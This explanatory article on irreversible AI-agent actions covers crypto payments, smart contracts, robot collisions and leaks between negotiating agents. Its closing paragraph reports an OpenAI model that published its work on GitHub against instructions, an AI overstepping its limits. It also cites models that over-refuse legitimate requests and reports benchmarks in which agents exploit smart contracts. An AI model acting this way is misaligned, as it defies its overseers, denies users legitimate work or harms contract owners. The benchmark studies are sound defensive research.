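In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in cryptocurrency and let it trade and post on the social network X. Strangers created a token in its name and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token at a time and sending it to people who asked for money.

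On 22 February a user called treasure David asked for 4 SOL (about $320 in the Solana blockchain's currency) to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 of its token and then sent him all the tokens it had, about 52 million.

Pash, writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, attributed the mistake to a software error that had crashed the agent's session that morning. He had started a new session, in which the agent read its old messages to catch up. From these it recovered its habit of giving tokens away, but it did not learn that it already owned 5% of the supply, because it had never written that down. It checked its balance only after buying the $300 of tokens, saw 52 million and assumed that it had just bought them all. This is Pash's own reconstruction, but it fits the facts better than the misplaced decimal point that some onlookers suspected,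 which would be unlikely to match the whole balance exactly. According to ForkLog, the agent itself posted that it had meant to send $4, perhaps because it confused four dollars with four SOL.

Estimates of the loss range from about $250,000 (ForkLog) to about $450,000 (Pash). SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* and the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) both put it at $441,000. These are market values, which assume that someone could sell 52 million tokens without lowering the price. According to SolanaFloor, the recipient sold them within about 15 minutes and reportedly received around $40,000, or 9% of the $441,000. The publicity then raised the price, and the same tokens were soon worth almost $550,000.

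After the sale, the recipient could not have returned all the tokens even if he had wanted to, because his $40,000 would have bought back only a small part of them. Luckily for Pash, the publicity also brought in trading fees, and his agent's wallet ended the weekend with more than $300,000. Pash also learned that newer versions of OpenClaw, the software that ran the agent, had apparently already fixed the error behind the crash.

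The recipient was a person, and nobody appears to have documented a comparable loss between two AI agents. This may be because payments between agents are still too few and too small to attract attention, or because companies settle such mistakes privately.

### Who bears the loss

In the United States, the loss from an agent's mistaken payment usually falls on the person or company the agent was acting for, though the rules depend on the type of payment, according to Mondaq. Under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, a customer who gives an agent the login details has authorized its payments, even those that go beyond what the customer intended. For wires and business payments, a bank that follows the security procedure it agreed with its customer can generally hold the customer to a payment the customer did not authorize. Consumers who pay by credit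 card have more protection because they can dispute the purchase, but the loss then falls on the seller.

The law is less clear on whether the user can recover the loss from the company that provides the agent. Mondaq gives the example of an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection, during which the traveller must clear customs and recheck bags. The ticket meets every condition the traveller set but is hardly usable. A court would have to decide what the traveller had implicitly asked for. The restaurant would face the same problem, because nobody told its agent not to buy 400 kilograms.

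Most financial firms do not offer to cover such mistakes. Kiplinger reports that American Express is the only credit card provider to protect customers against incorrect purchases by AI. Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull all introduced AI trading agents for ordinary customers in 2026, and Finder found that the terms of all five leave the risk with the customer. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 of missing assets when a brokerage firm fails, but it does not cover a trade that the customer never intended.

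Better records would settle some disputes. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, records the limits that the user approved and the information each company received. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, points out that AP2 does not determine who bears the loss. His example is an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it only to look for one. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service each have an accurate record, but no record connects the charge to the instruction. A bill before the US Senate, the AI AGENT Act, would require some agents to keep real-time records of what they do, but would not expressly require records that connect all the companies involved. Even complete records would not settle who should pay for the fish, because both agents followed their instructions.

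The UK government asked in July 2026 whether its rules on consent and liability should change for payments by agents. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) argues that few users will trust an agent with money if they bear every loss that their permissions technically allowed, but that useful services may become too expensive to offer if providers bear the cost of every unexpected result.

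### How the allocation of loss affects prevention

The present rules give users a strong reason to be careful. Users can set spending limits or give an agent an account with a small balance, but they can do little about how it interprets an order. The developer of the restaurant's agent could have prevented the mistake with one line of instructions, but standard contracts often limit the developer's liability to the fees it has charged. The risk of losing customers gives the developer some reason to fix errors, though mostly after someone has suffered one. The bank loses nothing when a customer's agent pays for too much fish, so it has little reason to question the payment.

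The supplier's incentive to check the order depends on how the restaurant pays. If the restaurant pays by card, the supplier could lose both the $3,600 and the 400 kilograms of fish, so it has reason to phone about an order ten times larger than usual. If the restaurant pays by stablecoin, the supplier already has the money and can fill the order without checking. It may phone anyway if it wants the restaurant's business next month. But a seller that expects to deal with an agent only once has no such reason, and finality is most useful in these one-time deals.

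Insurance could spread the losses more evenly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, reports on the Agentic Risk Standard, which researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two startups proposed in April 2026. For a job such as writing a report, a third party would hold the fee in escrow until someone had verified the work. Jobs are riskier when the agent needs the user's money before anyone can check the result. For these, the agent's provider would post collateral, and an underwriter could charge a premium and promise to reimburse the user if the agent failed.

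An underwriter would have reason to demand safer agents, and it could charge less for an agent that always states its units. But it has to know how often agents fail. If one order in 10,000 loses $3,240, the average loss is about 32 cents an order, which the restaurant could easily afford. If one order in 1,000 does, the average is $3.24, and a supplier that paid the premium itself would lose almost a fifth of its $18 profit. The researchers acknowledge that pricing these risks accurately will be the main obstacle.

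Many losses may also occur at once. Davidovic and Tourpe list highly correlated behaviour by automated systems among the risks of agent payments. If thousands of restaurants used the same model and an update made it omit the units from orders, an underwriter that had been collecting 32 cents an order would receive thousands of claims for $3,240 on the same day.

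## Executed smart contracts

Two agents can also use a smart contract, a program that holds the buyer's money and releases it to the seller once set conditions are met, so neither side has to trust the other. This protects the buyer from a seller who takes the money and disappears, but it also removes a chance for someone to check the bill and question it before payment.

### How a smart contract runs

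A developer writes the contract's code and publishes it at a fixed address on a blockchain. To use it, an agent sends a transaction that names the contract, the function to run, the inputs and any money to send. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) explains that every computer in the network runs the same transactions in the same order and so arrives at the same result. This means no bank has to decide whether the contract's conditions are met.

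Most contracts contain checks, such as whether the buyer has enough money. If a check fails, the network discards everything the transaction has done, and the sender loses only the fee for running it. Programmers call this a revert. In the fish order, the restaurant's agent could pay the supplier $360 and book a refrigerated truck in a single transaction. If the haulier's contract had no truck left, the payment to the supplier would fail too, so no refund would be needed. A single database gives the same guarantee, but a blockchain extends it to contracts that belong to different companies.

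If every check passes, the transaction joins the ledger and becomes as final as a stablecoin transfer, so not even the developer who wrote the contract can remove it. A revert undoes only changes to the ledger. If the supplier's staff start cutting fish as soon as they see the order and the payment then fails, the restaurant keeps its money but the supplier is left with fish it has already cut.

### The condition written and the condition meant

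Suppose the supplier sells its fish through a contract. The buyer enters a quantity, and the contract multiplies it by $90, collects that amount in stablecoins and holds the money until a courier reports delivering the same quantity. The restaurant's agent enters 40, and the contract collects $3,600. The courier delivers 40 crates and reports 40, so the contract pays the supplier. The developer meant "pay when the buyer has received what it ordered" but wrote "pay when the number delivered equals the number ordered". If the buyer and the courier count in different units, the second condition can be met when the first is not.

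A spending limit could have prevented this loss. On Ethereum, a blockchain that many smart contracts use, a contract can take a buyer's tokens only up to the amount the buyer has approved. If the restaurant's agent had approved exactly the $360 it expected to pay, the transaction would have failed and cost only the fee. But users often approve a very large amount once to avoid paying a fee for each new approval, and then the limit never blocks a payment. The restaurant did the same when it let the supplier collect payment for every order without asking again.

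The agent could also test the transaction on a private copy of the blockchain before sending it. The test would show $3,600 leaving the restaurant's account, but this helps only if the agent compares that amount with the $360 it expected.

### Who can change a contract

Some contracts are unchangeable. If the developer finds an error, the only remedy is to publish a corrected contract at a new address and ask everyone to move to it. Others are upgradeable. Usually, the address people use forwards their requests to a second contract that contains the rules, and an owner can replace that second contract with a new one. An owner can also be able to pause a contract, so that some or all of its functions fail until the owner turns them back on. A contract can be both upgradeable and pausable.

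| Type of contract | While the contract still holds the $3,600 | After it has paid the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Unchangeable | It will pay unless the code already includes a way to cancel | Only the supplier can return the money |
| Upgradeable | The owner can install new rules that refund the restaurant | New rules protect only later orders |
| Pausable | The owner can stop the payment while the companies talk | A pause stops further orders but returns nothing |

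An owner who can refund the restaurant can usually also take its money, so the power to correct a contract weakens the protection that made the contract attractive. Some owners limit their own power, for example by adding a delay before an upgrade takes effect. Others share it among the holders of a token, who vote on changes. Changing the ledger itself is far harder, though most of Ethereum's users agreed to change it in 2016 after a theft from a fund called The DAO.

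### MakerDAO's auctions on 12 March 2020

In MakerDAO, a lending system on Ethereum, a contract ran exactly as written in conditions its developers did not expect. Some of the parties that lost or gained money were simple bots that followed fixed rules, and none of them needed an AI model.

A borrower locks up ether, Ethereum's currency, as collateral in an account called a vault and receives a loan in Dai, a stablecoin that MakerDAO tries to keep at one dollar. The ether must be worth at least 150% of the loan (Kjäer 2021, *Quantitative Analysis of MakerDAO’s Liquidation System*). If its value falls below that, anyone can trigger a liquidation, in which the system auctions the ether to recover the loan and a 13% penalty. The borrower gets back any ether left over.

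Suppose a vault holds 10 ether as collateral for a loan of 1,000 Dai. At $194 per ether, the price before the crash, the collateral is worth $1,940 and the loan is safe. At $130, it is worth $1,300, and the auction begins. A bidder at the market price pays 1,130 Dai for about 8.7 ether, and the owner gets back the remaining 1.3 or so, worth about $170.

The bidders are mostly bots, called keepers, which resell the ether for a profit. In March 2020, a bid won if nobody beat it within ten minutes. The developers intended the ether to sell for a fair price, but the code only required the winning bid to be the highest, which gives a fair price only if other keepers are bidding.

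That day, as markets panicked over COVID-19, ether fell 43%, from $194 to $111, according to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*. So many people tried to move money that Ethereum could not keep up, and the average fee rose more than sixfold. Bids that offered the usual fee had to wait. MakerDAO's price data was also late, and at one point showed $166 when the real price was about $130. When the data caught up, the price in the system dropped more than 20% in one step, and many vaults became eligible for liquidation at once. Some owners had software meant to rescue their vaults when the price came near a chosen limit, but it failed because the price jumped past the limit.

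MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) says that about four keepers were active, and it explains what happened to each:

- The Maker Foundation, which supported the system's development, ran one that hit technical problems in the congestion and had trouble bidding for several hours.
- Another ran out of Dai. A keeper has to set aside Dai for its bids and then sell the ether it wins to get more, but the exchanges were congested too.
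- The remaining two began to bid zero or almost zero.

Kjäer adds that many bots did not check whether the network had processed their bids. Ethereum handles each account's transactions in order, so a single bid with too low a fee could hold up every later bid from that account. Other keepers may have chosen not to bid. Anthony Xie, the founder of a trading tool, wrote in an opinion piece that some users had bought ether for 170 Dai and sold it two hours later for 130.

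With so few rival bidders, bids of zero won 1,462 of 3,994 auctions (36.6%), according to figures Xie quotes from the research team whiterabbit. The winners received about $8.32 million of ether and paid only fees. Kjäer counts 4,094 auctions over two days and finds that only 1,210 raised enough to cover the loan. The worst hour was between 3 and 4 p.m. on 12 March, when almost 800 auctions ended, at least three-quarters of them at a price near zero.

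Some people suspect the congestion was deliberate. ForkLog's *Hackers Took Advantage of ETH Mempool Congestion to Steal $8.3M MakerDAO* reports a claim by the analytics company Blocknative that bots flooded Ethereum's queue with low-fee transactions after a trial run four days earlier. MakerDAO said it did not have enough evidence to confirm or rule out an attack. Congestion is the only established cause, and it was enough to produce the zero bids.

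### How the loss was divided

The vault owners lost less than the $8.32 million that the ether was worth, because they kept the Dai they had borrowed. In the example of the 10-ether vault, a winning bid of zero gives the keeper $1,300 of ether. The owner keeps the 1,000 Dai, for a net loss of $300, of which $130 would have gone to the penalty even in a proper auction. MakerDAO loses the 1,000 Dai that the auction should have recovered, so that amount of Dai remains in circulation without collateral.

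MakerDAO put its own shortfall at about 5.4 million Dai. BeInCrypto's *MKR Holders Vote Against Compensating Vault Owners Liquidated on Black Thursday* puts the owners' loss at about $2.5 million. The two figures do not add up to exactly $8.32 million, but they roughly match Xie's estimate that the system bore two-thirds of the loss. Some owners lost much more because they had used their borrowed Dai to buy more ether for the vault, and they lost that ether in the liquidation too.

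### What MakerDAO corrected and whom it repaid

Holders of MakerDAO's MKR token, who vote on the system's settings, quickly lengthened the auctions, to six hours by Kjäer's account. They also raised the maximum ether per auction from 50 to 500, so that keepers would have fewer auctions to follow, and accepted another stablecoin as collateral. Changing a setting takes only a vote, but some later corrections required new contracts, which MakerDAO published at new addresses.

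The longer auctions locked up a keeper's Dai for hours, so it might run out sooner. In August 2020 MakerDAO therefore limited how much debt could be under auction at once. All 356 auctions that Kjäer examined between 17 March and 17 November 2020 covered the loan, but none took place in a crash as severe as the one in March. MakerDAO later replaced the rising-bid auctions with ones in which the price starts high and falls until someone accepts it. ChainSecurity, a firm that reviewed the new code, says bidders can now take part without money of their own by borrowing it and repaying it within the same transaction. This removes the shortage of Dai that had stopped one of the keepers.

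MakerDAO also covered the system's own loss by creating new MKR tokens and selling them for Dai, under rules already in the code. By 29 March it had sold 20,980 MKR for 5.3 million Dai, nearly the whole shortfall. Existing MKR holders paid for this, since each of their tokens now represented a smaller share of the system.

The vault owners had no such rule. According to CoinDesk, the holders first voted in early April to refund them. A working group then prepared a plan. MakerDAO's *Vault Compensation Plan Approval Poll* (2020) offered several levels of compensation up to 24.67%, payable in new MKR, or zero, which would close the matter if it won a majority. The poll ended on 22 September with 65% for zero. ForkLog's *MakerDAO will not compensate users’ losses after ‘Black Thursday’* counts only 38 voters, who held a total of 87,899 MKR. They had a financial reason to refuse, because new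 tokens would have reduced the value of their own.

Peter Johnson, a vault owner, had already sued in April 2020 for up to $28.35 million on behalf of himself and others. He accused the Maker Foundation and related companies of negligence and of misrepresenting the risks. Xie notes that MakerDAO's own app had told users a liquidation would cost them a 13% penalty, and did not mention that they could lose everything in the vault. In September 2020 the judge sent Johnson to individual arbitration, according to *Maker Wins Motion To Compel Individual Arbitration* (2020) by Skadden, the law firm that defended the companies. The dispute was back in court by 2023, and in February the judge dismissed it but allowed Johnson to amend his complaint. Blockworks' *Maker firm settles for $1.16M with users liquidated in Covid crash* reports that the two sides settled in mediation that April, with the Maker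 Foundation denying wrongdoing.

The judge approved the $1.16 million payment on 9 February 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *$1.16 Million Crypto Platform Class Settlement Approved by Judge* (2024). This appears to be the only money the owners recovered as a group. It came almost four years after the crash and equals about 14% of the ether's value, or just under half of BeInCrypto's estimate of their losses. MakerDAO's holders had voted on new auction rules within weeks of the crash.

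### Hyperliquid on 10 October 2025

A larger loss of this kind took place on Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on its own blockchain. Its customers trade perpetual futures, which are bets on a coin's price that have no end date and that traders can make largely with borrowed money. Every bet has someone on the other side, so if a losing trader runs out of money, the exchange must find the rest elsewhere. It first tries to sell the losing position, then uses an insurance fund. If neither is enough, it closes the winning bets early, which traders call auto-deleveraging.

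Suppose a speculator's bot puts up $200 to bet that 10 coins, priced at $100 each, will rise. A hedger's bot takes the other side. It owns 10 of the coins and bets against them so that it neither gains nor loses when the price moves. The price falls to $70. The speculator has lost $300 but has only $200, and nobody will buy its position at $80, the price at which its money runs out. The exchange closes the hedger's bet at $80, so the hedger receives $200 instead of $300. Its 10 coins are now unprotected, and if the price falls to $50, it loses another $200.

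On 10 October 2025 cryptocurrency prices crashed, and exchanges closed about $19.3 billion of positions in at least 1.6 million accounts, according to SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, which notes that the cause is still in dispute. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) calls the event the largest use of auto-deleveraging so far, with several exchanges using it at once after their insurance funds ran out. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) estimates that Hyperliquid closed about $2.05 billion of positions this way, mostly within five minutes. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) divides the event into 16 rounds over eleven minutes, which left hardly any time for a person to object between rounds.

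Hyperliquid could pay a hedger for the lost profit, but it could not restore the protection for the minutes when the hedger needed it. How much of the loss was necessary is also unclear. An article on the website of MEXC, another exchange, quotes the researcher Tarun Chitra's claim that Hyperliquid took about $650 million more profit from winning traders than it had to, or 28 times the minimum. Any such estimate depends on what the closed positions would otherwise have been worth, and prices were changing by the second.

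It is also unclear how many of the traders were bots, so the case is better evidence about automatic rules than about AI agents. As in MakerDAO's auctions, the contracts worked as designed, and traders who had made no mistake lost money. Some of them may have decided not to return. *Autodeleveraging* found that the total value of open bets on Hyperliquid had fallen by almost half after the crash, while some competitors had recovered.

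### AI models and faulty contracts

In the fish order and in MakerDAO's auctions, a contract's code differed from what people meant by it. The code is usually public, so anyone can look for such differences and try to profit from them. In November 2025, an attacker stole more than $120 million from Balancer, a trading application, through an error in how its contracts rounded numbers. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can find and exploit such errors by themselves.

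In a project for Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench, a set of 405 smart contracts that attackers robbed between 2020 and 2025. An AI agent receives each contract's code and a private copy of the blockchain from before the attack. It then has 60 minutes to write a program that leaves the agent with more money than it started with. The researchers ran no tests on live blockchains. Ten models, given up to eight attempts at each contract, together succeeded on 207 of them (51%).

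Models may have read about some of these attacks during training, so the researchers looked separately at contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded on 19 of these contracts (56%) and took up to $4.6 million in simulated money. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that sum.

The researchers also ran two of the models once on 2,849 recent contracts with no known errors. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, so an attacker would have made an average profit of only $109 per flaw. But the cost of finding a flaw is likely to fall as models improve. One developer did not answer the researchers' warning, and an anonymous volunteer moved the money out and returned it to its owners. The researchers found no way to contact the other developer,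 and an attacker found the same flaw four days later and took about $1,000. Being able to pause or upgrade a contract would not have made it any safer if nobody was reading the messages.

Other tests gave very different results. EVMbench, which OpenAI and two blockchain firms released in February 2026, reported that the best agent could exploit 72.2% of a selected set of flaws. Peng and colleagues then tested five combinations of model and software on 22 attacks that happened after all of the models came out. None of the 110 attempts succeeded, although the best agent identified 65% of the flaws. Their agents had to collect the information and tokens they needed without hints, while SCONE-bench started each agent with a million units of the blockchain's currency. The gap between 56% and zero is probably due more to these conditions than to the models, and 22 attacks is a small sample.

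*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 541 past attacks. The top agent, which used GPT-5.5, took $57.4 million in simulation across 200 cases, at $2.39 per case. The best result was 43.7% for exploiting a flaw and 23.4% for repairing one. These percentages come from different tasks, so they do not prove that attacking is easier than defending. Still, an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a repair helps only if the contract can be changed or has not yet been published.

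Developers can use the same agents to check a contract before publishing it, while errors are still easy to correct. Peng and colleagues recommend this as a first check, but their best agent found only 47.5% of the flaws in EVMbench's collection. Such checks work best for familiar programming errors, and six of the 22 recent attacks relied on flaws that all or nearly all of the agents spotted. The supplier's fish contract could easily pass, because its arithmetic is correct, nobody can steal from it, and nothing in the code shows that the restaurant counts in kilograms.

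## Physical movements and public disclosures

Payments and smart contracts become final under rules that people wrote, and a court or a contract's owner can sometimes get around those rules. Nobody can undo a collision or make a supplier forget what it has read.

### When a stop command comes too late

A physical action has a point of no return, after which a command to stop can no longer prevent its effect. In the fish order, each fish has its own point of no return, so if the manager phones when the staff have cut 100 of the 400 kilograms, they can still save the other 300. For a moving machine, the point of no return comes before the harm, because the machine needs time to react and distance to stop.

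Suppose delivery robots from two companies meet in a loading yard. One robot's agent announces that it will keep left, meaning its own left. The other agent takes this to mean its own robot's left, so it moves its robot to the right to make room. Because the robots face each other, they are now in the same lane.

Each robot travels at 4 metres per second, about as fast as a person runs. It takes 0.25 seconds to react to a stop command, then slows by 2 metres per second every second.

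- While it reacts, it travels 4 × 0.25 = 1 metre.
- While it brakes, it travels its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate, or 4² ÷ (2 × 2) = 4 metres.

Each robot therefore needs 5 metres to stop, and the two together need 10. They approach each other at a combined 8 metres per second, so the point of no return comes 1.25 seconds before they would collide at full speed.

Now suppose the yard's monitoring software notices the problem and tells both robots to stop when they are 9 metres apart. They cover 2 metres between them before the brakes act. That leaves 7 metres, and they need 8 to stop. They hit each other at about 1.4 metres per second each. The late command still makes the collision less severe, because braking has removed seven-eighths of their kinetic energy.

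A payment system's rules set in advance when a payment becomes final, but a robot's point of no return depends on the conditions. On a wet floor that halves the braking rate, the two robots need 18 metres to stop. A network delay of half a second adds 4 metres to the original 10, while halving the speed cuts the original distance to 3 metres. If the stop command reaches only one robot, the other will drive into it unless its own sensors stop it. A command can easily reach only one robot when two companies share a yard, since each may be able to command only its own machines.

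### Damage and injury

If the collision only breaks the robots, the companies can buy new ones. They may argue about who should pay, but money makes up for the loss. If the collision injures or kills a worker standing between the robots, money can pay for treatment and lost wages, but it cannot give back a hand or a life. Courts award money for injuries and deaths because they cannot award anything closer to what the person lost.

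The two cases involve the same misunderstanding, speed and commands, and differ only in the worker's position. An agent that classifies its actions by the command it sends would therefore rate both cases as equally reversible. The worker also never agreed to deal with either company's agent.

A collision can cause losses far from the machines even if it injures nobody. On 16 July 2021 a fire broke out in a warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where robots collect groceries for the online supermarket Ocado. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reports that about 800 staff had left the building before the 15 fire engines and around 100 firefighters arrived. The brigade received the call at 12:42 and had the fire under control at 2:17 the next morning.

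Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes the fire to a collision between three robots. Bateman's *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* (2021) makes clear that this account comes from the company. Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado’s Erith CFC* (2021) reports that the fire brigade considered the cause unclear at that stage.

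Ocado reported no injuries and damage to less than 1% of the grid on which the robots run. The site was operational again two days later and sent out its first orders the following week. But the site normally handled up to 150,000 orders a week, and CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service* reports that the company had to cancel thousands. Ocado could repair the grid and refund its customers, but a refund could not get them their groceries on time.

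Ocado lost its whole Andover warehouse in 2019 after an electrical fault. It credits the limited damage at Erith to its fire precautions, many of which it introduced after a safety review that year. The new precautions seem to have worked, but they could only protect the warehouses Ocado still had.

All three robots at Erith belonged to one operator, which could stop them and rebuild the grid without anyone else's agreement. The fire is therefore evidence of how damage spreads from a collision, but not of how often machines from different companies misunderstand each other.

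### Why deleting a message does not withdraw it

A disclosure can cost money without any transaction going wrong. Suppose the restaurant pays $90 a crate, and its agent, while negotiating next year's price, tells the supplier's agent that the restaurant would pay up to $110. The restaurant's developer deletes the message a minute later, but the supplier's agent has already read it and raises the price to $110. At four crates a week, the extra $20 a crate costs the restaurant $4,160 a year, more than the $3,240 it lost in the fish order. Every payment is for the agreed amount, so the restaurant has nothing to dispute with its bank.

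The loss is smaller if the restaurant can buy elsewhere. If another supplier offers the same fish for $95, the first can raise its price only to about $95, and the leak costs the restaurant $1,040 a year. The restaurant can limit the damage by looking for other suppliers, but it cannot regain the bargaining position it had before the message.

In one respect, a disclosure to an agent is easier to undo than a disclosure to a person, because the supplier's developer could delete the message from the agent's memory. This works only if the figure has not reached a price list, a log or an employee. The restaurant would also have to trust the supplier to delete the message, even though the supplier stands to gain $4,160 a year by keeping it.

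The restaurant could keep the limit from its own agent, but then the agent could not tell which offers were acceptable. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes this dilemma. A buyer's agent uses the highest acceptable price to decide when to accept, make a counteroffer or walk away, but a seller's agent that learns this price can use it to work out how much more it can demand.

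Erdogan and colleagues tested ten recent models in simulated markets. In one market, three buyers and three sellers each named a single price at the same time. The software matched the highest offer with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and a pair traded if the buyer offered at least what the seller asked. In some rounds, the agents knew only how the buyers ranked by how much they valued the goods and how the sellers ranked by cost. In others, they knew everyone's exact values and costs, and sellers asked for more above their costs in these rounds with all ten models.

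Buyers also knew the sellers' costs in those rounds, and with nine of the ten models they offered less. Suppose the restaurant would pay up to $110 a crate and each crate costs the supplier $85.50. If each knows the other's figure, the supplier might ask for $105 while the restaurant offers $88, and no sale takes place, even though any price in between would have suited both. Agents using Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only the rankings and 64.1% when they knew the exact figures.

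More information sometimes helps. In another game, two agents with different preferences traded goods. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 5 agents achieved 72.1% of the possible gains when each knew only which goods the other preferred, and 85.6% when each also knew how much the other valued them. For other models, including GPT-6 Sol, combined gains fell when the agents had exact figures. The restaurant can get some of the benefit at little risk by telling the supplier which fish it prefers but not what it would pay.

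Knowing the other side's limit doesn't guarantee a better deal either. If only one of two bargaining agents had exact figures, that agent could still end up with the smaller share when the other made the first offer. Most of the tests disclosed both sides' figures, so they do not show how much a one-sided leak like the restaurant's would typically cost.

### Secrets that can be replaced

Some leaks can be remedied because the owner can make the secret useless. After a password leaks, its owner can change it so that the old one no longer works. A leaked medical record can't be remedied this way because the patient's medical history can't be changed.

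| Secret | Can its owner make it harmless? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Yes, by changing it | Anything that someone copied or changed before then |
| Payment card number | Yes, by getting a new card | Earlier purchases, which the customer may be able to dispute |
| Date of a product launch | No, but it stops being secret on that date | Any advantage that a competitor gained by preparing early |
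| Negotiating limit | Only partly, by finding other suppliers | Higher prices until the limit is out of date |
| Medical record | No | What the readers know about the patient |

The restaurant could replace its leaked negotiating limit by telling its agent to stop at $100 from now on, but the supplier has no reason to believe the new limit, because any buyer would claim to have one after such a leak. The restaurant may have to refuse a delivery at $105 and take fish off the menu for a week before the supplier takes it seriously. Even without such a refusal, the old figure becomes less useful as market prices and the restaurant's business change.

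Leaking a secret that can be replaced, such as a password, can expose information that can't be made private again. Suppose an agent posts the password to a clinic's patient records and the developer changes it ten minutes later. The old password no longer works, but anyone who downloaded the records in those ten minutes still has them.

### How often agents leak information to each other

A negotiating agent has to keep information private from someone who would profit from it. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models against a counterparty that presses for information or concessions. In one example, an agent is selling a used car for $15,000. The seller would accept $12,000 but has told the agent not to reveal this. When the buyer asks for the seller's lowest price, the agent answers $12,000.

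Nine of the models did comparatively well, but they still revealed a fact they were supposed to keep secret in 12% of runs and a private limit in 2%. In scenarios Li and Shi wrote after training their own models, the rates rose to 18% and 9%.

Even the 2% rate is high for a secret that its owner cannot replace. If the restaurant's agent negotiates once a week and has an independent 2% chance of revealing the limit each time, it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.98⁵²) of revealing it at least once in a year. With a 9% chance each time, the yearly chance is over 99%. The restaurant's real risk may well be lower, since most suppliers' agents will not press as hard as the ones in the test.

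Three of the other models leaked facts in only 3% of runs, but in 67% of runs they refused a legitimate request, such as an owner's request to summarize their own notes. Li and Shi tried written rules and further training, and each improved one of these problems but worsened the other. An agent can also give away a number without stating it. In the car example, the agent tells the buyer that the owner "seems pretty motivated", which suggests that she would take less.

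Leaks are also common when every participant is an agent and none of them is trying to extract secrets. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) set up 200 negotiations among three to seven agents, each with private information that affected the deal it needed. The agents' instructions listed what to keep private, but GPT-5 leaked 25.0% of these items, Claude Opus 4.1 31.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 50.7%. Most of the leaks were hints, and GPT-5 disclosed only 5.0% of the items in full. All three models are more than a year old. These are percentages of items, so they can't be compared with Li and Shi's percentages of runs.

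Agents can also leak more in longer conversations. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) simulated 4,410 combinations of two agents and a task, using freely downloadable models. One model leaked about three times as much over six turns as in a single turn, though others barely changed. Models that shared more of the information a task required also tended to leak more of what they should have withheld. With almost every model, the rate of leaks was highest in the first turn or two and then fell, so a person who reviews the conversation when it ends would find most of the leaks too late to stop them.

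A larger audience increases the risk, because each fact has to be suitable for every person who receives it. An assistant that knows five private facts and writes to a group of twelve can make up to 60 inappropriate disclosures. *MuPPET* (2026) found that every model it tested leaked private information, and substantially more in group conversations than in one-on-one ones.

A company that checks only its agents' final outputs will miss many leaks. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested systems in which one agent coordinates others, and found leakage of 68.8% in the messages between agents and 27.2% in the final outputs. It estimated that checking outputs alone would miss 41.7% of violations. If all the agents belong to one company, it may be able to delete such messages before an outsider reads them, but it cannot do so once one of the agents belongs to a supplier.

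One leak may also encourage others. In *Got a Secret?* (2026), Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa put 2,533 agents on a simulated social network for 25 simulated days and gave each a made-up human user with private details. Of about 111,000 posts and replies, about 2,500 revealed private information, and 767 of these touched on the user's mental health. Replies revealed private information 12.8% of the time when the previous reply had, and 1.6% of the time when it had not.

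Imitation may not explain the whole difference. In a forum for introductions, over 16% of posts and replies leaked something, compared with under 2% in some technical forums, so two leaks in a row may reflect the topic rather than imitation. An AI model judged what counted as a leak, and Priyanshu and colleagues treat their totals as an upper bound. In a separate test, they placed single agents on a frozen copy of the network, and in most runs added posts that made sharing look normal. Telling the agents not to reveal private information reduced GPT-5's leaks from 2,296 to 482, but reduced GPT-4o's only from 2,624 to 2,102.

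### Checks outside the model

Since instructions only partly work, developers can add a check that does not depend on the model's judgement. Waghmare and Sufi built one that tracks a whole session. Once an agent has read any data, the program treats each later action that could send data out as irreversible and asks a person first, unless every destination is on an approved list.

The researchers replayed recordings of earlier tests, some of which included attacks on the agent. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their program would have asked about all 29, while a simpler rule that asks before anything except reading would have caught 18. The program would have caught the other 11 because it treats visiting a web page as a possible leak, since the address an agent requests can contain private data. In 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have asked 1,904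 times, only nine more than the simpler rule.

This check would probably not have protected the restaurant's limit. The restaurant writes to its supplier every week, so the supplier would be on the approved list, and the message about $110 would go straight through. It would be safer to store the limit in an ordinary program that tells the agent only whether it may accept an offer. The agent then cannot reveal the limit because it never sees it, although a patient supplier could still find it by starting high and lowering its price until the agent accepts.

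### Unauthorized publication in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how one of the company's experimental models published its work against instructions. In an internal test, the model found an improvement to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions and opened a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code, on the public website GitHub.

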